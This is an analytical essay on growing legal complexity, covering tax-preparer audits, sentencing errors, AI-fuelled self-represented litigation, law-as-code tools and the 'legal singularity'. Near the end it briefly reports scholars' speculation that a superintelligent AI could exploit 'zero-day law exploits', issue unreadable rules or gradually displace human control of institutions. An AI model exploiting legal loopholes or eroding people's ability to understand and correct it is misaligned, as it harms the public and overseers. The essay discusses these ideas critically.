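In *A Review of the Year in the Court of Appeal, Criminal Division* (2026), the Judicial Office attributes unlawful sentences both to gaps in the information judges receive and to misunderstandings of "disparate and complex sentencing provisions". Determining whether the Code has made unlawful sentences rarer would require a new count like Banks's.

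### Nineteen visits to tax preparers

The American evidence on tax is more dramatic but less informative about experts. In early 2014, GAO investigators visited 19 randomly selected offices of tax-preparation chains in one metropolitan area. The investigator posed as a waitress with cash tips and two children, only one of whom lived with her, in ten visits, and as a mechanic with income from side jobs in the other nine. GAO worked out the correct returns in advance with help from Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation.

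Only 2 of the 19 preparers calculated the correct refund. Another four were within $52, and the remaining 13 overstated it by between $100 and $3,718. The Associated Press reported in *Audit Finds Problems in Most Tax Returns Done by Chain Preparers* (2006) that an earlier test also produced only 2 correct refunds out of 19, and that even those two returns contained errors.

GAO warned that 19 visits were too few to represent the industry, and it did not visit any law firms or firms of certified accountants. About 55 per cent of registered preparers in the United States belonged to a group that generally didn't have to pass any test. Some of the errors were also probably deliberate. Twelve of the 19 preparers left out the tips or side income. Two of them evidently understood the rule, because they calculated the mechanic's refund with and without the side income and showed him the difference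 before leaving the income out. All 13 large errors increased the refund, which would be unexpected if the preparers were merely confused.

Other preparers did seem confused. One asked her how long her older child stayed with her, and she said only at weekends. After consulting the office manager, the preparer wrongly told her that she could claim a tax credit for the child if nobody else did.

Training seems to help with such mistakes. GAO had earlier found that in Oregon, which makes preparers study and pass a test, the odds that a paid preparer's return was accurate were 72 per cent higher than for a comparable return elsewhere. California regulated preparers less strictly, and its returns were less accurate than those in the rest of the country. If a course and a test make that much difference, people can learn to handle much of tax law, and the chains' results mainly reflect preparers'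 lack of training and their incentive to please customers.

### How small errors add up

The visits also show how one error can cause another. A preparer left out the mechanic's side income, which made him look poor enough for a tax credit he was not entitled to. GAO calls these cascading errors, and they result directly from interdependence.

Interdependence also gives people more chances to go wrong. Suppose an answer depends on *n* linked steps, such as finding a definition, checking an exception or working out which version of the law applies. If someone gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of getting every step right is

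*pⁿ*.

A difference in accuracy that is hard to notice on a single step can determine whether the answer to a long problem is reliable. If a problem takes fifty steps and accuracy is 99 per cent per step, all fifty will be right only about 60 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, that rises to about 95 per cent.

The 99 per cent figure is an illustration, and real cases don't follow the formula exactly. Mistakes tend to occur together, because someone who misunderstands the word "household" will misapply it everywhere. For a given accuracy per step, this makes completely correct answers more common than the formula predicts. Some mistakes also don't affect the outcome. All 19 preparers rightly refused a credit for child-care expenses, but many gave the wrong reason.

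A reviewer who catches nine out of ten errors at each step raises the accuracy of each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent, which raises the chance of a wholly correct answer from about 60 to about 95 per cent. This is one reason a profession of fallible people can handle law that is too complex for any of them alone. Review works only if the reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the person under review. When Walker was sentenced, two lawyers had the chance to notice that seven is more than five, and both missed it.

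### Where fields meet

These calculations strengthen the case for specialisation, because a lawyer who does the same fifty steps every week will make fewer errors. The usual objection is that specialists fail on problems that involve more than one field.

*Padilla v Kentucky*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2010, is a good example. José Padilla had lived lawfully in the United States for more than 40 years when the police found marijuana in his truck. His defence lawyer told him he didn't have to worry about his immigration status because he had been in the country so long. Padilla pleaded guilty, and the conviction made his deportation almost certain. The lawyer might have handled the criminal charge well, but he made a mistake about immigration law, which was outside his specialism.

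The court held that defence lawyers must tell clients about the risk of deportation, and many public defenders' offices now employ or consult immigration lawyers. So a profession can close a gap between two fields once it knows the gap exists. Noticing a gap is harder, because a specialist may not know enough about another field to realise there is a question to ask. Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues found that references between the titles of the US Code have become denser, so new gaps may keep opening.

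Padilla's case shows that such failures happen, but not how often. The cases above don't suggest that these failures are the main problem. Walker's judge and barristers made their mistake within criminal law itself, on a question that criminal courts face regularly.

Another weakness of specialisation is that customers have to pay for it and often cannot judge what they are getting. When GAO investigators posed as a waitress and a mechanic to have tax returns prepared, price was no guide to quality. The waitress paid between 160 and 408 dollars, and the one preparer who got her refund right charged 260. A preparer who got the mechanic's refund right charged 311 dollars, while others charged him up to 587.

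### When nobody can check the answer

In all of these cases, somebody eventually recognised the mistake. The Court of Appeal could identify exactly which section Walker's sentence broke, and his barrister accepted at once that his own proposal broke another. GAO could compare the 19 returns with correct ones. Lawyers and judges had trouble producing the right answer but much less trouble recognising it once somebody explained it, so on this evidence the law has not become too complex to check.

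This evidence could hardly have shown anything else, though, because counting errors requires someone to know the right answer. A field in which nobody could check anything would produce no error statistics. A better sign that law had become too complex to understand would be two competent teams that study the same explanation for months, reach different conclusions, and cannot find the step where their reasoning diverges. In a five-to-four ruling on the death penalty, by contrast, the judges understand one another's arguments very well and disagree about which is right.

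Checking can also become too slow to be practical long before it becomes impossible. Lord Justice Treacy estimated that sorting out the errors in *Maxwell* had taken many times as long as the original hearing. A court can spend that much time on an occasional case, but not on every sentence it passes.

### Which complexity is worth keeping

Some legal complexity serves a purpose, and some is only bad drafting. Complexity is unnecessary if someone could rewrite the law more simply without changing the result of any case.

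Much convoluted wording seems to fail this test. Martinez, Mollica and Gibson (2024), in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, found that the US Code contains several times as many centre-embedded clauses per sentence as newspapers, academic writing or any of the other four kinds of text they compared. To find out why, they asked 200 Americans recruited online to write laws against crimes such as arson or drunk driving, and stories about people who committed them. The participants used more centre-embedding in the laws. It made no difference whether they wrote the text in one go or added details to an earlier draft, which counts against the theory that legalese builds up through repeated editing.

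Stories differ from laws in more than style, so in a second experiment 80 people wrote either a law or a tour guide's explanation of the same law for foreign visitors. The laws were again more convoluted. The researchers suggest that people write this way to make a text sound authoritative, much as a magic spell has to sound like a spell, and they conclude that legislators could simplify laws without losing any content. That seems likely for sentence structure but less certain for whole statutes, because a tour guide can leave out exceptions that the law itself needs.

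The Sentencing Code removed a different kind of needless complexity: scattered provisions and old versions of the law. The Law Commission drafted it to leave the available penalties unchanged and estimated that it would save about £256 million over ten years. Some provisions became longer because the drafters put certainty ahead of brevity.

Other rules are complicated because they distinguish between cases that somebody thought were different. The four-year minimum that Walker's barrister missed reserves extended sentences for people who have committed serious crimes. A better layout might have helped him notice it, but if Parliament removed the minimum, judges could give extended sentences to people who cannot receive them now.

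## Why law grows and what cheap AI does to its growth

Legislators usually add a rule in response to a known problem, such as a landlord who kept a deposit or a battery that caught fire. Few people campaign to delete a rule that has merely stopped being useful.

An article from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, compares accumulated rules to a road with too many signs. Each sign may warn of a real risk, but enough of them can distract a driver from a stop light. Because the harm comes from the total, a sponsor can truthfully say that the next rule looks worthwhile by itself.

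Deleting a rule also takes work. Someone has to find it, check which other provisions rely on it, and take the blame if it turns out to have mattered. The US Congress doesn't know exactly how many reports it requires from government agencies. According to a blog post by the chipmaker NVIDIA, official estimates range from 2,500 to 3,359, and in 2020 the Congressional Research Service knew of no search method that would give an exact count. Philip Howard, in *Fixing the Sixties*, argues that nobody in American government has clear authority to fix what doesn't work. But legislatures have the authority to repeal old law, so they probably lack the time and motive.

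Agencies have similar trouble, because in the United States they generally must go through the same public consultation to repeal a regulation as to adopt one. Courts add law as a by-product of deciding cases. A judge who decides whether a particular storm was "extraordinary" creates one more ruling for the next lawyer to read. Litigants have reason to argue about more of these questions in court than is good for everyone else. Kaplow (1997) points out in *General Characteristics of Rules* that a party will often spend more on swaying the outcome than the extra accuracy is worth to society.

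### How much complexity is worth having

Some of this growth is useful. Kaplow's 1995 model, which treats complexity as a trade-off, offers a way to work out when another distinction is worth adding.

Suppose factories discharge two chemicals, one much more harmful than the other, and the law replaces a single average fine with a separate fine for each. This improves a factory's behaviour only if the factory learns the law and tests which chemical it is discharging. In the model, factories with little to gain stop without checking, even though their fine might have been low. Factories with a lot to gain carry on without checking, and some are fined more than they gained. The benefit of the more detailed rule comes only from the factories in between, which pay to find out and then act on the answer.

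So heavy spending on compliance doesn't prove a law is too complex, since many people may find the detail worth learning. Widespread ignorance of the detail doesn't prove it either. Most drivers never learn which routes are open to hazardous loads, but the few who regularly carry such loads do, and Kaplow thinks that may be good enough. Courts, however, have to apply a distinction even in cases where it changed nobody's behaviour.

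A toy version of the model, with invented numbers, illustrates what cheap AI might do. Suppose a law draws *n* distinctions, its benefit to each person is 100(1 − 1/*n*), and learning it costs *c* per distinction. The net benefit is

100(1 − 1/*n*) − *cn*.

An extra distinction adds a benefit of about 100/*n*² and costs *c*, so the best number of distinctions is the one at which these are equal:

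*n* = √(100/*c*).

If *c* is 4, the best number is 5. If AI cuts *c* to 0.04, the best number is 50.

| | 5 distinctions | 50 distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 80 | 98 |
| Learning cost with AI | 0.20 | 2 |
| Learning cost without AI | 20 | 200 |
| Net benefit with AI | 79.8 | 96 |
| Net benefit without AI | 60 | −102 |

People with AI now pay 2 instead of the 20 that everyone paid before, and the law fits them better. A person without AI would have to pay 200 for a benefit of 98. In Kaplow's model nobody would do that, so this person would guess or give up the activity. Someone who gives it up loses the 60 they gained under the simpler law, while each AI user gains only about 16 from the move from 5 distinctions to 50.

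Lawmakers who care about everyone would therefore not choose 50 distinctions until almost everyone had AI. If everyone has to learn the law and each person's costs count equally, then with nine people in ten having AI, the average cost per distinction is about 0.44 and the best number of distinctions is 15.

The tenfold rise depends on how quickly the benefit of adding distinctions levels off. If every doubling of the number of distinctions added the same benefit, a hundredfold fall in cost would raise the best number a hundredfold, and people with AI would spend as much on learning the law as before. The calculation also assumes that the fiftieth distinction is as easy to learn as the fifth, which is unlikely when legal rules depend on one another. It leaves out the cost of drafting the law and applying it in court, and it assumes that the AI's answers are right. The least realistic assumption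 is probably that lawmakers choose the best number. Legislators who add each rule because it looks worthwhile by itself may go well past that number.

### Microdirectives

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) predict a kind of law with far more than 50 distinctions. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". These commands, which Casey and Niblett call micro-directives, would combine the certainty of a rule with the fit of a standard. For example, instead of a speed limit of 50 or a duty to drive reasonably, a driver might see a limit of 43 on her dashboard on a wet evening near a school, and 58 on the same road on a clear Sunday morning.

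The law would be simpler for the driver than it is now, because she would only have to read a number. But she couldn't learn the whole catalogue in advance, and if she thought 43 was wrong, she would need another machine to check it. Fuller wanted people to be able to learn the rules before they act, and the driver could do so only one command at a time.

Cheaper computing could also lead to shorter laws. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that computers make standards, such as "drive reasonably", more attractive. The main drawback of a standard is that people can't be sure how a court will apply it. If software can predict that from past cases, lawmakers have less need to write detailed rules.

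That seems plausible, but a short statute isn't necessarily simple. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) separates how detailed a law is from whether lawmakers supply the detail in advance or courts supply it afterwards. If software could predict exactly how courts would treat fifty kinds of driving, "drive reasonably" would have fifty distinctions in practice. A driver without the software would be no better off than under a statute that listed all fifty.

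### Loopholes and counter-rules

People who look for ways around a law also make it grow. The invented heating grant, for example, leaves a lodger's wages out of the household's income if the lodger pays at least 200 euros a month. A family with a working adult son could charge him 200 euros for his room and call him a lodger. Parliament would then add that relatives can't be lodgers, and if two families responded by swapping sons, it would need a rule about swaps. Each counter-rule is sensible, but an honest household with a lodger has to read all of them. Kaplow thinks such complexity may be unavoidable in tax law and could even save money if it discouraged people from devising these schemes.

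AI could make loopholes much cheaper to find. In *Human Indignity*, Yampolskiy (2018) predicted that a superintelligent AI in charge of a company would discover "zero-day law exploits", named after software flaws that attackers find before the maker does. The paper is speculative and includes no empirical tests. Drafters could also use AI to search a bill for loopholes before parliament passes it, which would avoid the need for some counter-rules later. It is hard to say whether drafters or taxpayers would gain more, because a taxpayer needs only one loophole while a drafter has to find them all, but parliament can close a loophole for everyone at once.

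### People who sue without a lawyer

The evidence about lawsuits is much better. American courts call people who represent themselves pro se litigants. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.3 per cent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.9 per cent afterwards. The average number of these cases rose from 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while the number brought by lawyers fell slightly.

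Before ChatGPT came out, the share was rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Afterward it rose by about 3 points a year, with no sudden jump at the release, as one would expect if people gradually learned to use a new tool.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found much the same increase. It was concentrated in areas where many people already sued without a lawyer, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and almost absent from areas such as patents. They also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026.

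Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that economic hardship and politics could explain the rise. Filings had been increasing since 2021, household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and federal agencies stopped bringing many of the suits that used to protect people who can't afford a lawyer. It also notes that AI detectors can be unreliable.

Shah and Levy's figures address part of this. People who fall behind on their debts mostly end up in court as defendants, but the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly while the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled. The overall pro se share rose from 11.4 to 14.5 per cent in fiscal year 2024, which ended before the change of government in January 2025. Politics may well have contributed to the further rise to 16.8 per cent in 2025. Both studies acknowledge that they can't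 prove AI was the cause, and Shah and Levy explain that everyone got access to each model at once, so there is no comparison group.

A figure that circulates in the legal press is less reliable. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reported that pro se employment suits had risen by 49 per cent in a year. The figure comes from Fisher Phillips, a law firm that defends employers. The firm's own *The ChatGPT Plaintiff* gives an increase from 4,100 to 6,400 cases, which is 56 per cent, and doesn't explain how the firm counted them. Pro se employment suits probably did rise. New England Biz Law Update's *AI fuels rise in pro se employment lawsuits, report finds* (2026) cites a finding by the analytics company Lex Machina that people without lawyers filed over 16 per cent of federal employment suits in 2025, up from under 10 per cent in 2021.

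It is less clear that these lawsuits make the law more complex. Cohen-Sasson used features of the text to identify complaints that people had probably drafted with AI. These cited more law than other self-drafted complaints, but courts dismissed 61 per cent of them, compared with 54 per cent of the others. Shah and Levy found that self-represented litigants clearly won fewer than 1 per cent of the cases that ended within 180 days, both before and after ChatGPT. A case dismissed early rarely creates an important precedent, so most of these suits give judges more work but add little to the law.

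### When both sides work faster

The work AI saves may not offset an increase in lawsuits. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that the savings can disappear, because the outcome of a lawsuit often depends on whether one side's work is better than the other's. If AI makes both sides more productive, each has to do more to get the same result.

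An invented example illustrates the mechanism. Two sides are fighting over a sum *V*, a page costs *k* to produce, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the pages filed. A side that files *x* pages against *y* expects to gain

*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *kx*,

and when both sides do the best they can, each files *V*/4*k* pages. With 100,000 dollars at stake and a cost of 50 dollars a page, that is 500 pages each, at a cost of 25,000 dollars. If AI cuts the cost to 50 cents, each side files 50,000 pages, still spends 25,000 dollars, and still wins half the time. The judge now has 100,000 pages to read instead of 1,000.

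Real judges don't count pages, and many courts limit the length of filings. But earlier technology has had disappointing results. Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Digital search made these easier to go through, but there were also far more of them to demand. Curl and colleagues cite a survey of large companies in which average yearly litigation costs rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, though they concede that the evidence on digitisation is too limited to prove cause and effect. Merger agreements also grew, from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016, although the law professor John Coates thinks the additions were useful responses to new legal risks.

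The recent court data fit the theory fairly well. Shah and Levy counted the entries in each case's official record during its first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases had 38 per cent more entries than before ChatGPT, and cases with lawyers had 23 per cent more. Cases didn't end sooner, and the mix of outcomes hardly changed.

The gains from AI don't cancel out when there is no opponent, as when someone writes a will, and they don't fully cancel out when one side currently does nothing. More than 70 per cent of Americans sued by debt collectors lose because they never respond. A debtor who uses AI to send a basic reply can defeat a meritless claim, and the collector can't regain the automatic win by filing more pages.

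Curl and colleagues also cite what they call a very rough forecast by the law professor Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. In fiscal year 2025, total federal civil filings were only about 14 per cent above their average before ChatGPT.

### Using AI to delete law

AI can also help with the search that makes old rules tedious to remove. RegLab, a research group at Stanford, built a tool called STARA that uses language models to go through a legal code and list every provision of a given kind. *What Is the Law?*, the paper that describes STARA, tested it by listing the reports that Congress requires, federal crimes, and San Francisco's commissions. Each time, it found provisions that earlier lists had missed.

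San Francisco's municipal code has nearly 16 million words. San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* calls regular culling of such a code "time-consuming, and resource-intensive". The office used STARA, an AI tool, to find every report the code requires from officials. According to Stanford HAI's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (2025), many of these reports were burdensome and could serve little purpose after decades, and the city attorney consulted city departments about them. According to Daily Journal's *San Francisco uses AI to streamline municipal codes* (2025), 174 obsolete reports were identified for deletion.

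According to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape*, RegLab has since searched 500 million words of state statutes for reporting duties, commissions and fees. Partly because of this work, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered state agencies to remove outdated requirements in a "regulatory reset". An order like this can change what agencies do under their own powers, but only the legislature can repeal a statute.

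These projects are good evidence that AI can find forgotten provisions, but weaker evidence that it can make law simpler for the public. Deleting 174 reports saves officials work, but few residents ever had to learn about them. Finding provisions that contradict each other would help people more, but it is harder because a contradiction involves at least two provisions. The roughly 60,000 sections of the US Code that Bommarito and Katz mapped form about 1.8 billion pairs. Checking for cross-references and shared subjects would rule out most of these pairs, but a search for reports only has to look at each section once.

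### Who can add and who can delete

Litigants can file more motions and companies can add clauses to their contracts without asking anyone, but legislators have to vote to repeal a statutory duty. AI makes all of these cheaper to prepare, but it doesn't remove the need for a vote, so without reform it will probably add more complexity than it removes.

Governments and courts can change that. A legislature can write an expiry date into a new rule, so that it lapses unless somebody justifies keeping it. Judges can limit the length of filings or, as Curl and colleagues suggest, appoint a neutral expert instead of letting each side hire its own. Lawmakers can also write rules to suit people without AI, which in the toy calculation means drawing closer to 5 distinctions than 50.

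If they don't, cheap AI will strengthen the case for automated courts by adding to the filings and legal complexity those courts are meant to handle. Shah and Levy suggest that the extra filings may require a new lower court that sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI. And if parliament writes laws with 50 distinctions because software can handle them, human judges will need the software too. Law would then outgrow human understanding partly because lawmakers had relied on AI to cope with the complexity.

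## Whether AI could sustain a legal system that people cannot follow

If parliament wrote laws with far more distinctions than anyone could learn and relied on AI to make them usable, the AI would have to apply the law to each case, keep the law consistent as it changed, and write new law when something unforeseen came up. It would also have to show people that it had done these things correctly.

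The last task is easy to overlook. Even if software decided every heating grant application correctly for ten years, an applicant it rejected still couldn't tell whether it had made a mistake in her case.

Software can apply the law in two main ways. Officials can rewrite it as a computer program, or a language model can read the statute as it stands.

### Law as a computer program

People have been turning statutes into programs since the 1980s. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), a paper on Italian elections, traces the idea to Marek Sergot and colleagues, who translated the British Nationality Act into code. Translating a statute into code exposes imprecise wording.

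A modern version is Catala, a programming language that lawyers helped to design. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, present it as a tool for taxes, benefits, pensions and other areas where the law is essentially a calculation. Their main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which covers people who sell their home at a profit. Its main provisions are roughly these:

1. The seller pays no tax on the profit if they owned the home, and lived in it, for at least two of the previous five years.
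2. This exemption covers at most $250,000 of profit.
3. For a married couple filing a joint return, the limit is $500,000 if either spouse owned the home for long enough, both lived there for long enough, and neither used the exemption on another sale in the previous two years.

A couple who made a profit of $400,000 would owe tax on $150,000 under the general limit and nothing under the higher one. If one of them moved in only a year before the sale, the higher limit doesn't apply. A further paragraph then sets a limit for each spouse as if they were single. The limit is $250,000 for one and zero for the other, so the couple owes tax on $150,000.

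In simplified form, the two limits look like this in Catala:

```
definition cap equals $250,000

exception definition cap
  under condition couple_qualifies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

The word "exception" gives the second definition priority whenever its condition holds. Without it, a qualifying couple would have two different caps, and the program would stop with an error. Such an error means that either the programmer made a mistake or the law contradicts itself.

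Writing the program also forces people to settle details. Catala has no built-in "year", because years differ in length, so the programmer enters two years as 730 days, following a tax regulation that fixes a year at 365 days. The programmer must also state that the two years of owning the home and the two years of living in it don't have to overlap, which the statute leaves implicit.

Merigoux and colleagues print each paragraph of the law next to its code and recommend that a lawyer and a programmer write the code together. When they did this for French family benefits, they found a bug in the government's own software. But checking such code is hard even for lawyers. In a small test, two of the seven lawyers spotted an error the researchers had planted.

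France calculated the whole country's income tax with software that only a handful of experts could audit, according to Merigoux and colleagues. The system was designed in 1990 and had 80,000 lines of code in an in-house language. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes a replacement called Mlang, which researchers built by reverse-engineering the old system and validated against the tax authority's private tests. The paper reports that the authority was officially moving to Mlang.

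So a large country can already run part of its law on software that few people understand. But if the software and the tax code disagree, the tax code prevails, and a taxpayer can argue in court that the software is wrong. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) considers the more radical option of making the algorithm itself the law. People could then object only to the law, not to how the program had applied it, and only those who can read code could look up their duties.

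### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

Even a very simple law leaves a programmer with choices. *Strict-ish liability?*, a blog post from the Uehiro ethics centre at Oxford, describes an American experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce speed limits, using the same record of a car's speed during an hour-long commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit, which could mean more than 500 in an hour.

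The programmers had to answer questions that the speed limit leaves open. A driver who speeds for a minute might have committed one offence or sixty. Police officers usually ignore a few miles per hour over the limit, but the law doesn't include that allowance. Even with cruise control set to the limit, the car went over it on hills.

The experiment somewhat exaggerates the problem. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were students at West Point, the US military academy, and received different instructions. Some were told to follow "the letter of the law", while others got a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked. The researchers thought a good specification and rigorous testing could prevent much of the variation.

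Legal training alone doesn't stop people from translating the same law into different code. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites a study in which legally trained people coded the Australian Copyright Act, and their versions diverged unless they first agreed on the meaning of key terms. People can reach such agreement, but whoever decides, for example, that a minute of speeding is one offence is making a rule that parliament didn't make.

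These choices can affect elections as well as speeding tickets. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* tests competing readings of Italy's electoral law on data from the 2022 general election. The law is ambiguous, so anyone who turns it into software has to interpret it, and different interpretations can produce different results from the same votes.

Legal standards are even harder to put into code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Australian commentators believe only prescriptive rules translate readily into code and provisions requiring judgement need a human decision-maker. For example, a Catala program could award a delayed passenger 250 euros, but a person would first have to decide whether the storm that caused the delay was "extraordinary".

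### Language models that read ordinary statutes

A language model can read the statute without a programmer's help and attempt an answer about the storm, but its accuracy is harder to establish.

In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme found that GPT-3 beat earlier systems on a set of tax questions but did poorly on simple statutes they had invented, which it could not have seen in training. That model is long out of date. TaxCalcBench, released in 2025, tests whether models can calculate whole US federal tax returns. The best model at its launch got fewer than a third of them right, partly because models misused tax tables and made calculation errors. Models have improved a lot since then, and they can use an ordinary program for the arithmetic.

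Newer work often combines the two approaches. *Grading Executable Legal Rules* lists Law&Order, a 2026 project by Han and colleagues that tests an executable tax program against TaxCalcBench's independently prepared returns. If a language model writes such a program, people can inspect the code and test it before it affects anyone. The program will also give the same answer every time, whereas a model that rereads the statute for each case might not.

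A test's reliability depends on where its "right" answers come from. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules*, earlier work generally compared programs with the administration's own code, a calculator, the programs themselves or a single official outcome. A program that copied the tax authority's mistakes could get full marks on a test whose answers came from the authority's software. The paper therefore proposes grading programs against independent records of real outcomes, using the legal status of small and medium-sized businesses in Korea as its example.

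Few of the tests it lists vary the date of the law from case to case. Before the Sentencing Code, English judges struggled to work out which of several versions of the law applied. A model's high score on one year's tax rules doesn't show that it could have worked this out for them.

Applying detailed rules to agreed facts is the task AI seems most likely to master. Programs already do this for taxes and benefits, and language models make those programs cheaper to write.

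### Keeping the law consistent and writing more of it

Contradictions are easier to find in code than in prose. A program called an SMT solver can work out whether any possible set of facts meets a list of conditions, without trying every case. In principle, an official could use a solver to check whether any household could qualify for two conflicting exceptions. *DueList* (2026), a paper about improving these solvers, takes some of its test problems from Catala programs for French family and housing benefits. This suggests that the method could work on real benefit rules, although the paper doesn't look for flaws in French law.

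A solver finds only logical conflicts. It wouldn't flag a benefit that vanishes when someone earns one euro too many, because that rule contains no contradiction. When two rules do conflict, someone has to make a political choice about which one takes precedence, though software can propose an answer.

AI systems already help write law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, mentions a Brazilian city that used AI to draft legislation about water meters in 2023, and similar plans in the United Arab Emirates and the US Department of Transportation. People can read the Brazilian law like any other. Kolt is more worried about future AI agents that outperform people at almost everything, and argues that they could undermine several conditions Fuller thought law had to meet.

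AI agents could make the law unstable by producing new rules faster than people can read them. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words a day. Agents could easily write more than that, and nobody would then know what the law was on a given day. They might also make the law unintelligible by basing judgments on reasoning that people cannot follow, or make compliance impossible, for example by expecting people to take precautions against an unfathomable number of risks.

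Some of these dangers are easier to avoid than others. Parliament could require a year's delay before any new rule takes effect, or limit how many rules a machine may issue. It could also ban duties that people can't meet, although it would need to recognise them first. Unintelligible reasoning is the hardest to deal with, because requiring the agents to reason in ways people understand might remove the advantage of using them. Kolt acknowledges in a footnote that AI could make laws more consistent, which would arguably strengthen the rule of law.

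### The legal singularity

Benjamin Alarie, a Canadian law professor and co-founder of a company that sells tax-prediction software, is much more optimistic. He uses the term "legal singularity" for a future in which AI makes the law's answer to any set of facts knowable at once. He and Abdi Aidid defend the idea in their book *The Legal Singularity* (2023). Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, a critical reading of the book, sets out its argument in steps, which come down to this:

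1. Uncertain law is unjust, because it makes legal advice expensive and lets powerful people exploit the doubt.
2. A legal system without uncertainty would therefore be fairer, since everyone could find out where they stood.
3. Machine learning can already predict court decisions accurately in some fields.

If this is right, the size of the law hardly matters, because people need only the answer to their own question. A delayed passenger could enter her flight number and learn immediately whether the airline owed her 250 euros. The airline would have less reason to refuse, because it would know that she knew. This would help people who can't afford a lawyer, or can't tell a good tax preparer from a bad one, far more than today's law does.

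Aidid and Alarie's evidence for the third step is a set of models that predict how US courts apply the economic substance doctrine, under which a court can disregard a transaction that has no real purpose except to save tax. The models are more than 90 per cent accurate, but the significance of that figure depends on how one-sided the cases are. If the government won 85 per cent of them, a program that always predicted a government win would be 85 per cent accurate. A model that is wrong in one case out of ten also leaves considerable uncertainty.

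Markou argues that models like these learn how courts have corrected past errors, but not how courts extend old rules to new situations. For example, a model trained on rulings up to 2008 would probably have predicted that the delayed passengers in *Sturgeon v Condor* had no right to compensation. If they had believed it and not sued, the Court of Justice would have had no case in which to decide otherwise. Accurate predictions could therefore keep the law from developing by discouraging the lawsuits that change it.

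This objection is weaker against language models, which can both predict what a court will do and write arguments for a new reading of a statute. A good one might have come up with the argument that won in *Sturgeon*, but somebody would still have had to decide whether to accept it.

Markou also thinks that prediction moves discretion to the people who choose the data, categories and thresholds, rather than eliminating it. Aidid and Alarie reply that computational law, like ordinary legal reasoning, relies on established rules and facts. That reply isn't enough, because the 52 programmers had the same speed limits and speed data and still disagreed by hundreds of tickets.

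Markou concludes that the legal singularity would be "no longer law", meaning that it would keep the vocabulary of law but lose the slow process of argument and appeal through which people can change it. This is partly a dispute about the word "law". The practical question is whether people would have time to object before a decision took effect. Even if a system predicted outcomes instantly, parliament could still require a waiting period for objections before decisions were enforced.

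Aidid and Alarie point out that most people don't know the law now, which is a good reply to the fear that AI would make it unknowable. Markou accepts that courts are slow, expensive and unequal, but argues that access to the contracts, data and models behind an automated system would be even more unequal than access to courts. That is probably true of the power to design the system, but less obviously true of getting an answer from it, since an app can give answers for free and lawyers rarely do.

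### The argument from unverifiable law

People could accept that AI predicts decisions very well and still object to law that only machines can read. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Law has a fair claim to people's obedience only if they, or others acting for them, can consent to it, contest how officials apply it, and correct it when it turns out badly.
2. People cannot do these things with law that no person understands.
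3. If only machines can read the law, no person understands it.
4. So law that only machines can read has no fair claim to people's obedience.

Members of parliament often vote on long bills that they haven't read, so their consent to law is already weak. But somebody has read each part and can warn the others about it. If machines wrote the detailed rules, parliament could approve only a goal, such as fewer road deaths. Many different rules would serve that goal, including lower speed limits and a ban on driving at night, and a member who votes for the goal hasn't agreed to any particular rule.

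People can sometimes contest a decision without understanding the law. Anna can prove that Ben pays her 250 euros a month even if she doesn't know why it matters. To dispute the law itself, she could hire a rival AI to argue for her, but another machine would then have to decide which of the two was right. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) draws on the legal theorist Laurence Diver, who points out that code lacks law's procedures for establishing legitimacy beforehand and providing a remedy afterwards. Because code leaves little room for reinterpretation once it runs, its designers have to build in ways to challenge it from the start.

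People can also notice some bad results without understanding what caused them. Merigoux and colleagues describe French military families who received a three-cent paycheck because of faulty payroll software, and nearly a million Americans who got the wrong Covid relief payment or none. A three-cent paycheck is obviously wrong, but an error that underpaid everybody by 2 per cent might last for years. Correcting even an obvious error requires somebody to find its cause.

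So the second premise is too strong as stated. People could still contest and correct to some extent under law they didn't understand, though much less than they can now. They might also lose this ability gradually. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work. If AI does the work, institutions have less reason to serve those interests, and voting and other forms of deliberate control also weaken. In a passage that Kolt quotes, they warn that the legal system could become "not just complex but incomprehensible to humans".

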